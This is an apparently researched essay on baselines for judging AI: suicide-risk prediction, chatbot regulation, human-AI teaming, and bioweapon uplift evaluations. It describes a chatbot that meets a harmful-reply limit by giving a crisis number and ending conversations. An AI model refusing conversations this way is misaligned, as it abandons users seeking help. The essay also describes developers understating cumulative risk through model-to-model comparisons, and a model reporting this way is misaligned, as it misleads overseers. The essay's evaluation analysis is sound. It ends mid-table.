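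The British principle ALARP, "as low as reasonably practicable", sets two limits on risk. A risk above the upper limit is intolerable whatever the benefits, and one below the lower limit needs no further work. Between the limits, the operator must keep reducing the risk until further measures would cost far more than they are worth. An operator whose system just meets the upper limit therefore still has a duty to improve it.

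European Union (2013) rules for significant changes to railways also allow alternatives to comparison with existing practice. A company can compare the change with a similar system, follow an established code of practice or estimate the risk explicitly.

GAMAB works well for railways because existing railways are already very safe, so a new system that matches them will rarely cause harm. In suicide prediction, the same rule would allow a high rate of error because experts often make mistakes. Its success on railways is therefore a poor argument for using it in suicide prediction.

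MEM avoids that problem but would be hard to enforce for a chatbot. Suppose a chatbot has a million users, of whom 100 would die by suicide in a year without it. MEM would allow the chatbot to cause 10 more deaths. But chance alone moves the yearly total up or down by about 10, so nobody could tell a chatbot at the limit from a harmless one. Even if researchers knew the background rate exactly, they would need about 8 million users to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10% increase. Any workable limit for chatbots has to apply to something easier to observe than deaths.

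### What the law asks of chatbots

US states have so far regulated what companies do. California's SB 243, which took effect in January 2026, requires operators of companion chatbots to have and publish a protocol for preventing their chatbots from producing content about suicide or self-harm. The protocol must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. From July 2027, operators must also report each year how many referrals they made.

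Since November 2025, New York law has required an AI companion to have a protocol that makes reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts and self-harm, and to refer the user to crisis services when it detects either.

Neither law uses a human baseline, so an operator cannot defend itself by showing that therapists also overlook suicidal users. Both laws impose fixed duties, but neither sets a limit on harm, such as a maximum rate of missed users. California's referral count will not show how many users were missed, because it doesn't include the total number at risk. A company that made 10,000 referrals might have detected nearly every user at risk or only a tenth of them.

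Illinois took a stricter approach in August 2025 by banning the use of AI to provide therapy, regardless of how well it scores. Licensed professionals may still use AI for tasks such as administration.

In November 2025, the FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee met to discuss mental health devices that use generative AI, none of which the agency had yet authorised. The FDA asked the committee about the benefits and risks of such devices, what evidence developers should provide before selling them, and how to monitor them afterwards. One hypothetical case was a chatbot that provides therapy to adults with depression. The committee only gives advice, and its meeting set neither an error limit nor a human score for devices to match.

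A numerical limit would probably require converting benchmark results into probabilities of dangerous failure, as Yu and colleagues propose. They note that safety engineers express acceptable risk as a target for that probability, while 79% of the 210 AI safety benchmarks they reviewed rely mainly on pass or fail rates. In one of their examples, an older Anthropic model refused 97.8% of harmful requests about self-harm. About 5 in 10,000 real queries fall into that category, so roughly 1 query in 90,000 would lead to a failure. A regulator could set a limit on that rate, although it measures bad replies rather than injuries.

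### The objection that any number is arbitrary

Critics of fixed limits can point out that the people who use them also choose them. Van Veen (2014), in *Is it safe enough?*, objects that railway companies set their own boundaries in the risk matrix, a chart they use to sort hazards into acceptable and unacceptable by likelihood and severity.

Accuracy limits for suicide prediction vary widely. *The ‘double whammy’ of low prevalence in clinical risk prediction* (Fanshawe and Fazel, 2021) describes a review that used targets of 80% sensitivity and 50% specificity and found that all 35 studies it assessed were at high risk of bias or not accurate enough. Woodford and colleagues proposed a much stricter minimum of about 92% sensitivity and 82% specificity.

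Targets like these can lead to bad choices if nobody specifies how harmful a missed case is compared with a false alarm. The invented AI fails the 80% target for sensitivity. Among the 10,000 patients, a tool that exactly met both targets would find 480 more of those who come back, but it would also raise 3,780 more false alarms. The AI would therefore have the higher net benefit at any treatment threshold above about 11%.

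Deriving the limit from a treatment threshold makes it less arbitrary, since anyone who disagrees can say which harm they would weigh differently. People also don't have to agree on an exact ratio. Someone who thinks a missed case is 4 times as bad as a needless intervention and someone who thinks it is 9 times as bad should both choose the AI for the 10,000 patients. Only someone who puts the ratio at about 10 or more should prefer to intervene for everyone.

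Hospitals still make this choice when they decline to name a number. If a hospital gives extra care only to the 1,756 patients its clinicians flag, it is in effect treating the 13% risk among the rest as too low to act on. Vickers and colleagues argue that a prediction can't guide decisions unless somebody knows what risk would justify acting.

The remaining disagreement is about values. Seyedsalehi and Fazel note that patients and clinicians weigh errors differently, and that a clinician might reasonably require a higher risk before admitting someone who has good support at home. This is a serious problem for a national limit that applies to every patient, but less so for a limit on one intervention, such as a follow-up call, where most people's risk thresholds are likely to be low.

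### When nothing meets the limit

A strict limit can also leave patients with worse care, because a hospital that rejects an AI system may keep relying on clinicians who are less accurate than the AI.

A defender of fixed limits can answer that the hospital should apply the limit to its clinicians as well. If both the AI and the clinicians fail, the hospital has to change how it manages its patients. At a threshold of 5%, it should offer the extra care to everyone, which has a net benefit of 0.116, compared with 0.078 for the AI and 0.043 for the clinicians. In that case, the fixed limit leads to a better outcome than comparing the AI with the clinicians would.

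The hospital could also keep the clinicians' list and use the AI only to add patients to it. If the two made independent errors, the combined list would include about two-thirds of the patients who come back, up from 31%, while specificity would fall from 85% to 81%. At a threshold of 10%, the net benefit would be 0.087, higher than for the AI alone. In practice, their errors would overlap, so the gain would be smaller, but the combined list could never miss more patients than the clinicians do now.

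These answers assume the hospital has another option. If it can't help everyone and would otherwise keep using its clinicians' ratings, a limit that blocks the AI protects nobody. A fixed limit is therefore easier to defend as a condition for denying people care based on a prediction than as a reason to keep using a less accurate method.

A limit on harm from chatbots would have to count the people a chatbot failed to help as well as its harmful replies. If a regulator counted only harmful replies, a company could comply by having its chatbot give out a crisis number and end the conversation whenever a user mentions suicide. The chatbot would have almost no harmful replies on record, but some users who wanted to talk would lose the only conversation they were having about suicide. Net benefit avoids this problem for predictions because it counts missed cases as well as needless interventions.

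## The view that AI should improve on what would happen without it

When a chatbot cuts short a conversation about suicide, how much the person loses depends on what they would do instead. Some people would call a friend or a crisis line, and others would search the web or tell nobody. On this view, those alternatives are the fair baseline. An AI system should leave people better off than they would be without it, whether or not it matches an expert or meets a fixed limit.

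On this view, an AI can help or harm people only through the difference it makes. An AI that predicts less accurately than a good psychiatrist can still help patients at a hospital with no psychiatrist on duty at night. An AI can also predict far better than clinicians and help nobody, because staff ignore its flags or every patient already gets the same care. Comparing error rates doesn't show whether the AI helps in either case. This standard also compares the AI with the person who would otherwise do the work, who may be at the end of a long shift, rather than with the average clinician.

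### What chatbot users would otherwise do

Thomas Insel, a psychiatrist who directed the US National Institute of Mental Health from 2002 to 2015, applied this standard to chatbots in *Chatbot Safety* (February 2026). He estimates that about 28 million Americans use ChatGPT for psychological support, while roughly 36 million adults are in outpatient therapy. Worldwide, about 1.2 million of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users show explicit signs of suicidal intent each week.

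Insel argues that with so many people using chatbots, it is unsurprising that some die by suicide, as some people in therapy do. The important question is whether chatbots make things better or worse. A count of deaths among users can't show whether chatbots raise or lower the total, although a transcript can show that a chatbot responded badly to one person.

Insel's main data come from Slingshot, the company that makes Ash, a chatbot designed for psychological support. An automated judge rated 800 of 20,000 real conversations as high risk. Ash's own safety classifier had caught 456 of them. Clinicians reviewed the other 344, judged 80 to be high risk, and found that Ash had responded appropriately in 77 of those. Slingshot therefore counts 3 misses in 800, or 0.38%. Leaving out the 264 conversations that the clinicians did not consider high risk raises the figure to 0.56%, which is still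 low.

Insel finds these results reassuring but calls them a lower bound, because nobody knows what the automated judge missed. He also acknowledges that there is no comparable figure for human care. The closest evidence he offers is that, among people who die by suicide, about half are in treatment for a mental disorder and most deny suicidal intent when asked. This suggests that human care often fails to detect risk, but it doesn't show what Ash's users would have done without Ash.

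For someone who would otherwise use a general chatbot, Slingshot has a more useful comparison. On one set of difficult prompts, ChatGPT 5.2 gave harmful replies 42% of the time and Ash 6%. For someone who would otherwise talk to nobody, it matters more whether the conversation leads to help. Insel says there is little evidence that displaying a crisis number leads people to get help. In the only study of uptake he found, about a third of users said they would follow through, and nobody checked how many did. He would like chatbots to connect people directly with crisis services or with staff who can book appointments.

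### Two imperfect checks

An AI can also work alongside a person as a second check. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (Radpour, 2026) uses this possibility to criticise the conclusions drawn from LabSafety Bench, which tests how well AI models recognise hazards in scientific laboratories. Its developers judged current models unsafe to deploy because none exceeded 70% accuracy at identifying hazards.

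Radpour calls this cutoff arbitrary because laboratories already rely on fallible people. Suppose a researcher catches 80% of hazards and an AI catches 70%. If their errors are independent, an AI that does not clear the 70% bar would still reduce the share of missed hazards from 20% to 6% (20% × 30%). A tired researcher on a night shift might catch only 50%, and the same AI would reduce that share from 50% to 15%.

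The 6% figure assumes that the researcher's misses and the AI's misses are independent. Of 100 hazards, the researcher misses 20 and the AI misses 30. If the AI catches all 20 that the researcher misses, none get through. If the AI misses those same 20, all 20 get through, as many as without the AI. The accuracy scores are the same in both cases, so they show only that the two together miss between 0% and 20% of hazards.

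Errors tend to overlap when some hazards are harder to spot than others. In this example, the researcher and the AI have the same overall scores as before, and their errors are independent within each type of hazard.

| Of 100 hazards | Obvious | Subtle | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Researcher catches | 76 | 4 | 80 |
| AI catches | 68 | 2 | 70 |
| Both miss | 0.6 | 14.4 | 15 |

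The share of hazards missed is now 15% instead of 6%, because the person and the AI both usually miss the subtle ones. Radpour expects AI errors to differ from human ones, since a language model does not get tired or become used to danger. This is a good argument for lapses of attention, but a weaker one for hazards that are hard to recognise. In suicide prediction, a patient who hides their intentions could mislead both the clinician and a model that relies on the clinician's notes. A model that uses years of health records has a better chance of catching what the clinician missed.

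Even the range of 0% to 20% assumes that the researcher stays as careful as before and acts on every correct warning. A researcher who stops checking and relies on the AI will miss 30% of hazards, more than they would without it. Radpour acknowledges this problem and considers uncritical deference to the AI the most dangerous case.

The calculation also leaves out false alarms, which Radpour treats as a nuisance compared with a missed hazard. That may be reasonable in a laboratory, but in a hospital a false alarm can lead to someone being detained, a harm that net benefit includes.

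### What happens when people work with AI

Experiments can measure the combined result directly. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled more than 100 experimental studies. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), by the same researchers, used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of which were in the earlier review. The table gives the differences, in standard deviations, with 95% confidence intervals.

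| Performance of people working with AI | 2024 review | 2026 review |
|---|---|---|
| Compared with people alone | +0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) | +0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) |
| Compared with the better of the two alone | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) |

If scores are normally distributed, a gain of 0.53 means the average person with AI does better than about 70% of people without it. This supports Radpour's main claim, since people working without AI are the relevant comparison when they would otherwise do the task. The negative figures matter to an organisation that could let either the AI or the person do the task alone. They probably arise because people sometimes overrule the AI when it is right and follow it when it is wrong.

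The two reviews found different results for the case Radpour describes, in which the person is more accurate than the AI. In the 2024 review, combining people and AI improved performance when the people were stronger and reduced it when the AI was stronger. In the 2026 review, people with AI did much better than people alone when the AI was stronger, but not when the people were. A laboratory whose staff catch more hazards than the AI therefore can't count on a gain close to the 14 points in Radpour's example.

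Results also vary widely between the studies behind both averages. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that small studies may have inflated the gain over people alone, and only 171 of their 1,955 results included a test of the AI alone. Combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, though this does not show that dividing the work caused the improvement. Haupt and Brynjolfsson, in *AI Should Not Be An Imitation Game*, argue that researchers should test people and AI together more often, partly because such tests are more realistic.

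For suicide prediction, the AI is often more accurate than the clinician. In the study by Nock and colleagues, adding the clinicians' assessment to patients' answers and health records raised the one-month AUC only from 0.77 to 0.78. But a statistical model combined the information, so the study does not show what clinicians would do if they saw the model's score.

### A trial of suicide-risk alerts

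*Risk Model–Guided Clinical Decision Support for Suicide Screening* (Walsh, Ripperger and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial that gave clinicians a model's warnings in neurology clinics at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. The clinics did not routinely screen every patient for suicide risk. When a patient checked in, the model used health records to estimate the chance of a suicide attempt within 30 days. The estimate was at least 2% at 596 of 7,732 visits, and a computer randomly assigned each of these visits to one of two alerts.

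One alert interrupted the clinician with a pop-up window and placed a notice in the patient's summary panel. The other only placed the notice, which the clinician could open for details. For comparison, the researchers also checked notes from visits by patients with similar predicted risk in the previous year, before the alerts existed.

| | Pop-up | Notice only | Previous year |
|---|---|---|---|
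| Visits | 289 | 307 | 832 |
| Clinician decided to screen | 121 (42%) | 12 (4%) | no data |
| Notes recorded an assessment | 63 (22%) | 11 (4%) | 64 (8%) |

The same model produced both alerts, so its accuracy cannot explain the difference between 42% and 4%. A hospital that judged the model only by its AUC could not anticipate this difference. The 42% overstates how much screening took place, or at least how much clinicians documented, because only about half of those decisions led to an assessment in the notes.

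Neither group went without the model, so the trial has no randomised comparison with usual care. Comparison with the previous year suggests the pop-up nearly tripled documented screening, but other things may have changed between the two years. Documented screening was less common with the notice alone than in the previous year, so the notice may have done nothing or even made clinicians less likely to ask.

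The trial was also too small to measure whether the alerts prevented suicide attempts or deaths. The researchers found no record of either, or of suicidal thoughts, in the 30 days after any visit, even though the model's average estimate of about 3.4% implies roughly 19 attempts among the 561 patients. Clinicians documented too few assessments to have prevented most of those attempts. Either the model greatly overestimated the risk in neurology patients, or the medical centre's records missed attempts that people survived without treatment or with treatment elsewhere.

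If the records were complete, the true rate was probably below about 0.5%. If it was 0.5% and the alerts prevented 17% of attempts, a trial would need about 99,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. The 17% figure is the reduction that Ross and colleagues assumed for safety plans with follow-up calls.

Walsh and colleagues call for a larger trial against standard care. *Study protocol for a stepped-wedge, randomized controlled trial* describes such a trial, which compares usual suicide-prevention care with the same care plus a risk model in three large US health systems. In a stepped-wedge trial, sites start using the new method at different, randomly chosen times, so the sites still waiting serve as the comparison group.

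### How much AI adds to a person's ability to do harm

The same reasoning applies to tests of whether an AI could help someone make a biological weapon. A model adds little danger if it only repeats what a web search would find. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, define harmful capability uplift as the increase in a person's ability to cause harm beyond what conventional tools allow. They recommend testing how well people perform with ordinary tools such as web search, how well the AI performs alone, and how well people perform with the AI. The uplift is the performance of people with the AI divided by that of people without it.

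The ratio alone doesn't show how capable people become with the AI. An AI that raises the success rate from 1% to 5% has an uplift of 5, while one that raises it from 40% to 80% has an uplift of only 2, although it enables ten times as many additional successes. If nobody succeeds without the AI, the ratio is infinite, and Vaccaro, Song and colleagues treat such cases as needing the closest scrutiny. Anyone making a safety decision therefore needs both success rates as well as their ratio.

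Uplift trials are slow and expensive, so developers often test a model alone and compare it with experts. One such test, the Virology Capabilities Test (2025) from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, has 322 questions about practical laboratory work.

| Who took the test | Questions | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Expert virologists | Text-only subset | 21.1% |
| OpenAI's o1 | SecureBio's recommended format | 35% |
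| OpenAI's o3 | SecureBio's recommended format | 44% |
| Pre-release GPT-5.5, April 2026 | Full test | 52.0% |
| Beam, November 2026 | Text-only subset | 52% |

The expert and Beam scores come from the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), and the o1 and o3 scores come from Reed, McCaslin and Righetti's *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025). The rows use different sets of questions, so small differences between them mean little. But models also clearly outscore experts when both answer the same questions. According to *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks*, o3 already did twice as well as expert virologists on the text-only subset, and SecureBio found that GPT-5.5 outscored every expert who took the test.

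The experts' low score makes it hard to tell how alarming this is. The questions may require rare knowledge that a dangerous person could otherwise get only from a few specialists. But the score may be low partly because people get credit only if they identify every correct statement in a list. If each question had six statements and errors were independent, someone who judged 77% of statements correctly would score 21%, and someone who judged 90% correctly would score 53%. The experts would then know much more than their score suggests, and the model's lead over them would be smaller.

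Expert baselines also depend on the conditions the experts work under. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) describes how researchers obtained these baselines for tests in this format. Experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use any resource except language models and colleagues. A specialist with a real problem would probably take longer and ask a colleague.

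A high score also doesn't show that a novice could use the answers. In that study, novices with language models were about four times as accurate on biology questions as novices without them. But in a randomised trial of laboratory tasks with 153 novices, Hong and colleagues (2026) found that those with language models did about 1.4 times as well as those without them. The confidence interval ran from 0.7 to 2.6, so the models may have made no difference or more than doubled performance.

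Beating experts also no longer distinguishes new models from each other on many of these tests. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* reports that models mostly scored below expert baselines in early 2023 but have since clearly passed them on most published multiple-choice tests of biological risk.

### What developers should report about the human score

A poor human baseline makes an AI for suicide prediction look safer than it is, because the AI has less to beat. In a test of dangerous capabilities, such a baseline makes the AI look more dangerous than it is. *STREAM (ChemBio)* warns of this second error and lists what developers should disclose so that readers can judge the comparison.

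A developer that compares a model with people should report, along with the scores, the number of participants, their qualifications, how researchers recruited them, any differences between the human test and the AI's, and the time and resources participants had. For full credit, the report should also explain how researchers motivated participants to do well and how long participants typically spent on a question. Without these details, readers can't tell whether experts failed because the questions were hard or because they had little time and no reason to try.

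A developer can justify leaving out a human baseline if one would be infeasible or uninformative. For example, it may be illegal to give people the test, or earlier models may already far exceed experts. The developer can then use a more capable model as the reference point, or a score that a panel of experts considers worrying. Using the panel's score replaces the relative standard with a fixed limit.

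Reed and colleagues checked three reports from spring 2025 against these criteria. Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the model only with other Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added published expert scores, Gemini outperformed the experts on three of six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. But the experts had taken a harder version of the virology test, which makes the model look better by comparison.

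*STREAM (ChemBio)* also warns that comparing models only with other models can hide a gradual rise in danger, which it calls ratcheting. Suppose novices succeed at a harmful task 10% of the time, and five successive models each raise that rate by 4 percentage points, bringing it to 30%. Each developer can truthfully report that its model adds little to what is already available, although together the models have tripled the success rate.

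### When the alternative differs or changes

The main objection to this standard is that "without the AI" can describe more than one situation. Suppose 1,000 people write to a chatbot at night about suicidal thoughts, and 10% of them reach a human service afterwards.

| What they would do without the chatbot | People | Would reach a human service without it | Reach one with it |
|---|---|---|---|
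| Tell nobody | 700 | 14 | 70 |
| Search the web | 200 | 10 | 20 |
| Call a crisis line | 100 | 100 | 10 |
| Total | 1,000 | 124 | 100 |

The chatbot helps more people in the two larger groups reach a service, but it reduces the total because it diverts 90 people who would have called a crisis line. If only 50 people would have called and the other 50 would have told nobody, the total without the chatbot falls to 75, and the chatbot increases it. The chatbot's effect therefore depends on how many people would have called without it, which a transcript of the conversation does not show.

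The condition without AI is also hard to preserve in a study. For *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 researchers who had run or were running trials of what AI adds to human performance. The researchers described models that changed during a study, participants who differed in their skill with AI, and control groups that could easily use AI. Suppose an AI raises people's success rate from 20% to 40%, but a quarter of the control group secretly uses it. The control group will then succeed 25% of the time, and the measured gain will be 15 points instead of 20. In a test of dangerous capabilities, this error would make the model look safer than it is.

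Researchers can reduce these problems by specifying the alternative in advance, including the tools people may use and the date. They can report results separately for people with and without other help. They can also compare a new model with the tools available before modern AI, to show how much AI has added in total, and with the models people already use, to show how much the new model adds.

The objection is harder to answer when the AI itself makes the alternative worse. If people switch from a crisis line to a chatbot and the line loses its funding, later users will have nowhere else to get help, and the chatbot will look better by comparison. A trial that randomly assigned individual users would not detect this, because both groups would have the same diminished crisis line. Randomly assigning whole regions would capture more of the effect if each region funds its own services and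 the trial lasts long enough for them to change. Where such a trial is impossible, evaluators can at least use the services that existed before the chatbot as the baseline, so that they don't count it as an improvement when the chatbot only replaces help it displaced.

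## The view that suicide risk should not be rated at all

NHS England now rejects the assumption behind every comparison so far, that someone should be estimating which patients will harm themselves. In *Staying safe from suicide* (April 2025), it instructed mental health practitioners to stop sorting patients into low, medium and high risk of suicide, a practice it calls unacceptable.

The instructions extend a 2022 rule for people who have self-harmed from NICE, which writes clinical guidelines for England. In its guideline NG225, NICE advises against using risk scales or low, medium and high categories to predict suicide or repeat self-harm, or to decide who gets treatment or who goes home. The Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB) has also called for an end to tools that sort patients this way.

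### What the 80% figure shows

NHS England points out that of the 17 people who die by suicide in the UK each day, five are in contact with mental health services, and staff had judged four of those five (80%) to be at low or no risk at their last contact. In the newest national data, Appleby, Kapur and colleagues (2026), in *Annual Report 2026*, put the share at 81% for 2013 to 2023. Wyder, Ray and colleagues (2021), in *Suicide risk assessment in a large public mental health service*, found a similar pattern among 68 Australian patients who died within 31 days of contact with a service. Staff had classified 75% as low risk and none as high.

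A service that gave extra care only to patients rated above low would therefore have missed about four-fifths of those who died. That is a strong reason not to treat a low rating as proof of safety.

NHS England goes further and says the figure shows that ratings don't work. The figure alone can't show that, because it leaves out everyone who survived. It gives the sensitivity of the ratings, about 20%, but their accuracy also depends on how many of the surviving patients staff rated as low risk. In England, 35.5 of every 100,000 mental health patients died by suicide in 2023. At that rate, 355 of a million patients would die by suicide, and 284 of them would be in the low-risk group if the 80% figure held. The table shows what this would mean if staff rated different shares of all patients as low or no risk.

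| Share of all patients rated low or no risk | Deaths per 100,000 rated low or no risk | Deaths per 100,000 rated higher |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 30 | 142 |
| 80% | 36 | 36 |
| 60% | 47 | 18 |

Suppose 80% of patients who die by suicide had been rated low risk. The value of the ratings then depends on what share of all patients staff rate as low risk. If they rate 95% as low, the other patients die by suicide at almost five times the rate of the low-risk group, so the ratings contain useful information. If they rate 80% as low, the ratings are worthless, and at 60% they are worse than guessing.

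Studies that also followed the survivors suggest that risk categories are somewhat informative. Teismann and colleagues describe a meta-analysis of 37 studies that combined at least two facts about each psychiatric patient to identify a high-risk group. Over about five years, 5.5% of that group died by suicide, compared with 0.9% of the other patients. Even so, about 95% of the high-risk patients did not die by suicide, and 44% of the deaths were among patients outside the high-risk group.

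Timing also complicates the 80% figure. Appleby and colleagues report clinicians' views of the patient's immediate risk, but 54% of the patients who died had last been in contact with services more than a week before their death. A clinician who saw no immediate danger may have been right about a patient who died two months later. NHS England could fairly reply that this is the problem with ratings, because a rating stays in the notes even though suicidal impulses can change within minutes.

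### What replaces the rating

NHS England instead asks practitioners to start with an open conversation with the patient about suicidal thoughts, past and present, and about what has kept the patient safe so far. Together they then write a formulation, a shared account of the current problem and what makes it worse or better.

A clinician who reads only that a patient is at "medium risk" does not learn what makes the patient more likely to attempt suicide or what helps to keep them safe. In NHS England's example, a man called Jamil attempted suicide after his business failed and has not ruled out trying again. He is more likely to act on suicidal impulses when he drinks, has a migraine or feels like a burden. His brother, exercise and hopes for a new business help to keep him safe.

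The last step is a safety plan, which the patient helps to write. It lists the patient's warning signs, ways of coping, distracting activities, people to ask for help, professional contacts and ways to make their surroundings safer. If the patient needs urgent help, the practitioner should arrange it immediately and tell colleagues how concerned they are and what period the concern covers, for example "I'm very concerned about their safety today".

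That sentence is still a judgement about short-term risk, even without a category. Some supporters of the guidance want it to go further. Huber, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Risk is dead. Long live risk*, object that clinicians must still produce a "risk formulation". But a formulation is harder than a score to turn into a cutoff for care.

The evidence that this approach works better than rating is encouraging but limited. Teismann and colleagues cite an initial study in which letting patients tell the story of their crisis reduced suicidal thoughts more than a standard risk assessment did. They also cite an Australian service that replaced risk categories with an assessment of needs and severity. This change was associated with a 35% fall in repeat visits for suicide attempts, though other changes in care may explain part of the fall.

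### What this means for testing AI

If clinicians should stop sorting patients by suicide risk, comparing them with an AI at this task measures a skill that neither should be using. Raising the AI's sensitivity from 50% to 70% would make no difference, because the hospital would have no use for its flags.

NICE took much the same position on research. Its *Evidence review for risk assessment and formulation* (2022) included machine learning in its question but found no evidence on its benefits or harms. The committee considered recommending research on this but decided against it, partly because new evidence would be unlikely to change practice.

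There are other reasons to doubt the value of sorting patients by risk. In the 10,000-patient example, offering help to everyone worked better than relying on either the clinicians or the AI when the treatment threshold was 5%. Spittal and colleagues also advise against using current algorithms to decide who gets treatment.

An AI could still have a role in needs-based care, such as summarising a patient's old notes before the conversation so that the patient does not have to repeat painful details. Evaluators would then have to compare patients' outcomes with and without the AI. They could sensibly start with the outcomes NICE's reviewers looked for: repeat self-harm, suicide, satisfaction with care, distress, quality of life and use of services.

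### Could better prediction rescue the rating?

Teismann and colleagues doubt that rating suicide risk would work well enough even if someone builds a much more accurate predictor, because they think the limit is structural rather than technical. Suicide is rare, and roughly half or more of people with suicidal thoughts do not tell anyone. Between 11% and 17% of people who have attempted suicide report that they had neither suicidal thoughts nor a plan beforehand, and an interviewer cannot discover an intention that does not exist yet.

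The problem gets worse over the short periods that matter most to clinicians. Teismann and colleagues modelled the number of false alarms for each correct prediction of suicide after discharge from a psychiatric hospital, assuming a sensitivity of 56% and a specificity of 79%. The last column shows the same calculation for the invented AI, whose flags multiply the odds by 10.

| Time after discharge | Patients who die by suicide | False alarms per correct flag | False alarms per correct flag, invented AI |
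|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 0.008% | about 4,600 | about 1,200 |
| 1 week | 0.06% | about 660 | about 180 |
| 1 month | 0.17% | about 220 | about 58 |
| 1 year | 0.48% | about 77 | about 21 |

The AI removes almost three-quarters of the false alarms in every period, but nearly all of its flags over a day or a week are still wrong.

These estimates may be too pessimistic, because they assume that a method predicts the next day no better than the next few years. A current suicidal plan could well be a better guide to the coming week than to the distant future. The estimates also count a one-week flag as a false alarm if the patient dies in the second week, although a follow-up call prompted by the flag might have helped. But for half of all one-week flags to be right, a flag would have to multiply the odds of suicide by about 1,800, and no adjustment seems likely to close a gap that large.

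Teismann and colleagues limit their conclusion to predictions about individuals. They accept that machine learning might help health systems identify groups at higher risk and decide where to send resources.

### The case for keeping a rating

The United States has nearly the opposite rule. The Joint Commission, which accredits health care organisations there, requires providers of behavioural health care to screen everyone aged 12 and over for suicidal thoughts with a validated tool (*National Patient Safety Goal for suicide prevention*, 2018). They must also assess people who screen positive, and document the overall level of risk and a plan to reduce it. The Joint Commission's *Reducing the Risk for Suicide* sets similar duties for hospitals treating patients mainly for behavioural health conditions.

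The two countries conflict directly over the documented level of risk, which American providers must record and English services should remove from their systems. The Joint Commission wants it recorded so that every clinician who might meet the patient knows about the danger. The countries differ less over screening. Screening tools include questions about suicidal thoughts, and NHS England also wants practitioners to ask about them, though as part of a broader conversation.

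Other critics think the English authorities went beyond their evidence. Seyedsalehi and Fazel (2026), in *Clinical guidelines on self-harm and suicide prevention*, point out that NICE's review included only two studies. Both compared ratings by different kinds of staff, and one supplied the 4,879 predictions by emergency staff that Woodford and colleagues later pooled. Neither study compared rated patients with unrated ones. NICE acknowledges that it based its recommendations mostly on the committee's experience. NHS England then extended them to all mental health patients without a new evidence review.

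This criticism is persuasive but limited. NICE lacks good evidence that tools do more harm than good, but nobody has good evidence of the reverse either. Seyedsalehi and Fazel, who would like better tools to have a role, also oppose introducing them before researchers test their effect on patients.

### Deciding who gets scarce care

The hardest problem for the English approach is that care is scarce. A service may be able to write a safety plan with every patient, and according to *Prediction models for self-harm and suicide*, some experts would also offer psychological therapy to everyone who comes to hospital after self-harm. But few services can give everyone intensive treatment. RCPsych (2025), the psychiatrists' professional body, welcomed NHS England's guidance but warned that its members' workloads were increasingly unmanageable.

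Hart, Lignou and Fazel, in *Health Justice, Resource Allocation, and Age in Suicide Risk Assessment*, agree that everyone should receive care without being rated where that is possible. Where it isn't, they argue, some patients will go without care however staff choose between them, and a long waiting list is also a way of denying care. They think NICE addressed only how to plan one patient's treatment, which is a different problem from deciding which patient goes first.

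Their main example is age. In the year after an emergency visit for self-harm in England, the suicide rate is 1,874 per 100,000 among men aged 55 and over, and 111 among women aged 15 to 24. Suppose a service sees 1,000 people from each group and has 400 places on an intensive programme. About 20 of the 2,000 will die by suicide within a year, 19 of them older men. Dividing the places equally between the groups would reach about four of the 20, while giving every place to older men would reach seven or eight.

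Using age alone, without any scale or algorithm, therefore nearly doubles the number reached. Hart and colleagues argue that ignoring such differences may amount to indirect discrimination against older patients, whom clinicians are already less likely to refer to specialist services. But giving every place to older men would exclude the young women, who are at higher risk of repeat self-harm. Who should get priority depends on which outcome the service most wants to prevent, and on who would benefit from the programme, which a risk score does not measure.

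Allocating by need also requires judgements that can be wrong. NICE advises primary care staff to prioritise a referral when a patient's distress or suicidal intent is increasing, the assessor is concerned, or the patient asks for more support. These are sensible reasons, but staff can misjudge distress, and a patient who hides it and doesn't ask for support may wait longest.

Teismann and colleagues concede that a needs-based approach has no clear rule for when to intervene or with whom. They would also assess how severe the person's suicidal thoughts and behaviour are now, much as doctors respond to chest pain according to its severity without first predicting who will die. They would use coercion only with patients who lack the capacity to make their own decisions. Yet they accept that most people who seem severely suicidal will not die in the near term, and that some who seem less suicidal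 will. A service that allocates care this way still has an error rate, though it may be harder to measure if nobody records a rating.

### What the two sides disagree about

Both sides accept that predictions about individuals are often wrong, and neither has evidence that rating patients prevents suicides. They disagree mainly about what a rating is for. NICE and NHS England object to using it to decide whether a patient gets care. The Joint Commission wants it used to alert other staff, and Hart and colleagues want it used to help order a queue. A rating that is too inaccurate to justify sending someone home can still be better than the date of referral for ordering a waiting list.

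How an AI's score is used therefore matters as much as its accuracy. If every patient can have a safety plan, nobody needs a score to decide who gets one. But if a hospital has 400 places for 2,000 patients, it already has to choose among them, and the AI should have to do better than the hospital's current method.

The remaining factual dispute is whether staff who see a risk score deny care more often than staff who don't. Seyedsalehi and Fazel say there is currently no evidence on this and call for research.

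## What a low human score can mean

Clinicians' low scores support different conclusions depending on what caused them. The clinicians may have judged badly, researchers may have measured their judgement badly, or the patients' behaviour may have been impossible to predict.

If clinicians judge badly, another method could do better with the same facts, so an AI should have to beat the best statistical tool. If the measurements are poor, beating the human score proves little, and comparing patients' outcomes with and without the AI is safer. If nobody could have foreseen the outcome, the AI will fail too. A hospital would then need either a fixed threshold for deciding when a prediction is too weak to act on, or a way to allocate care without predictions.

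### When a correct warning looks false

Clinicians usually treat the patients they rate as high risk, so a correct warning can look like a false alarm if the treatment works.

Suppose clinicians rate 1,000 of 10,000 patients as high risk and the other 9,000 as low risk. Without extra care, 30% of the high-risk group and 10% of the low-risk group would self-harm. The hospital gives extra care only to the high-risk group, which halves their risk.

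| | Without extra care | With extra care for the high-risk group |
|---|---|---|
| High risk, self-harmed | 300 | 150 |
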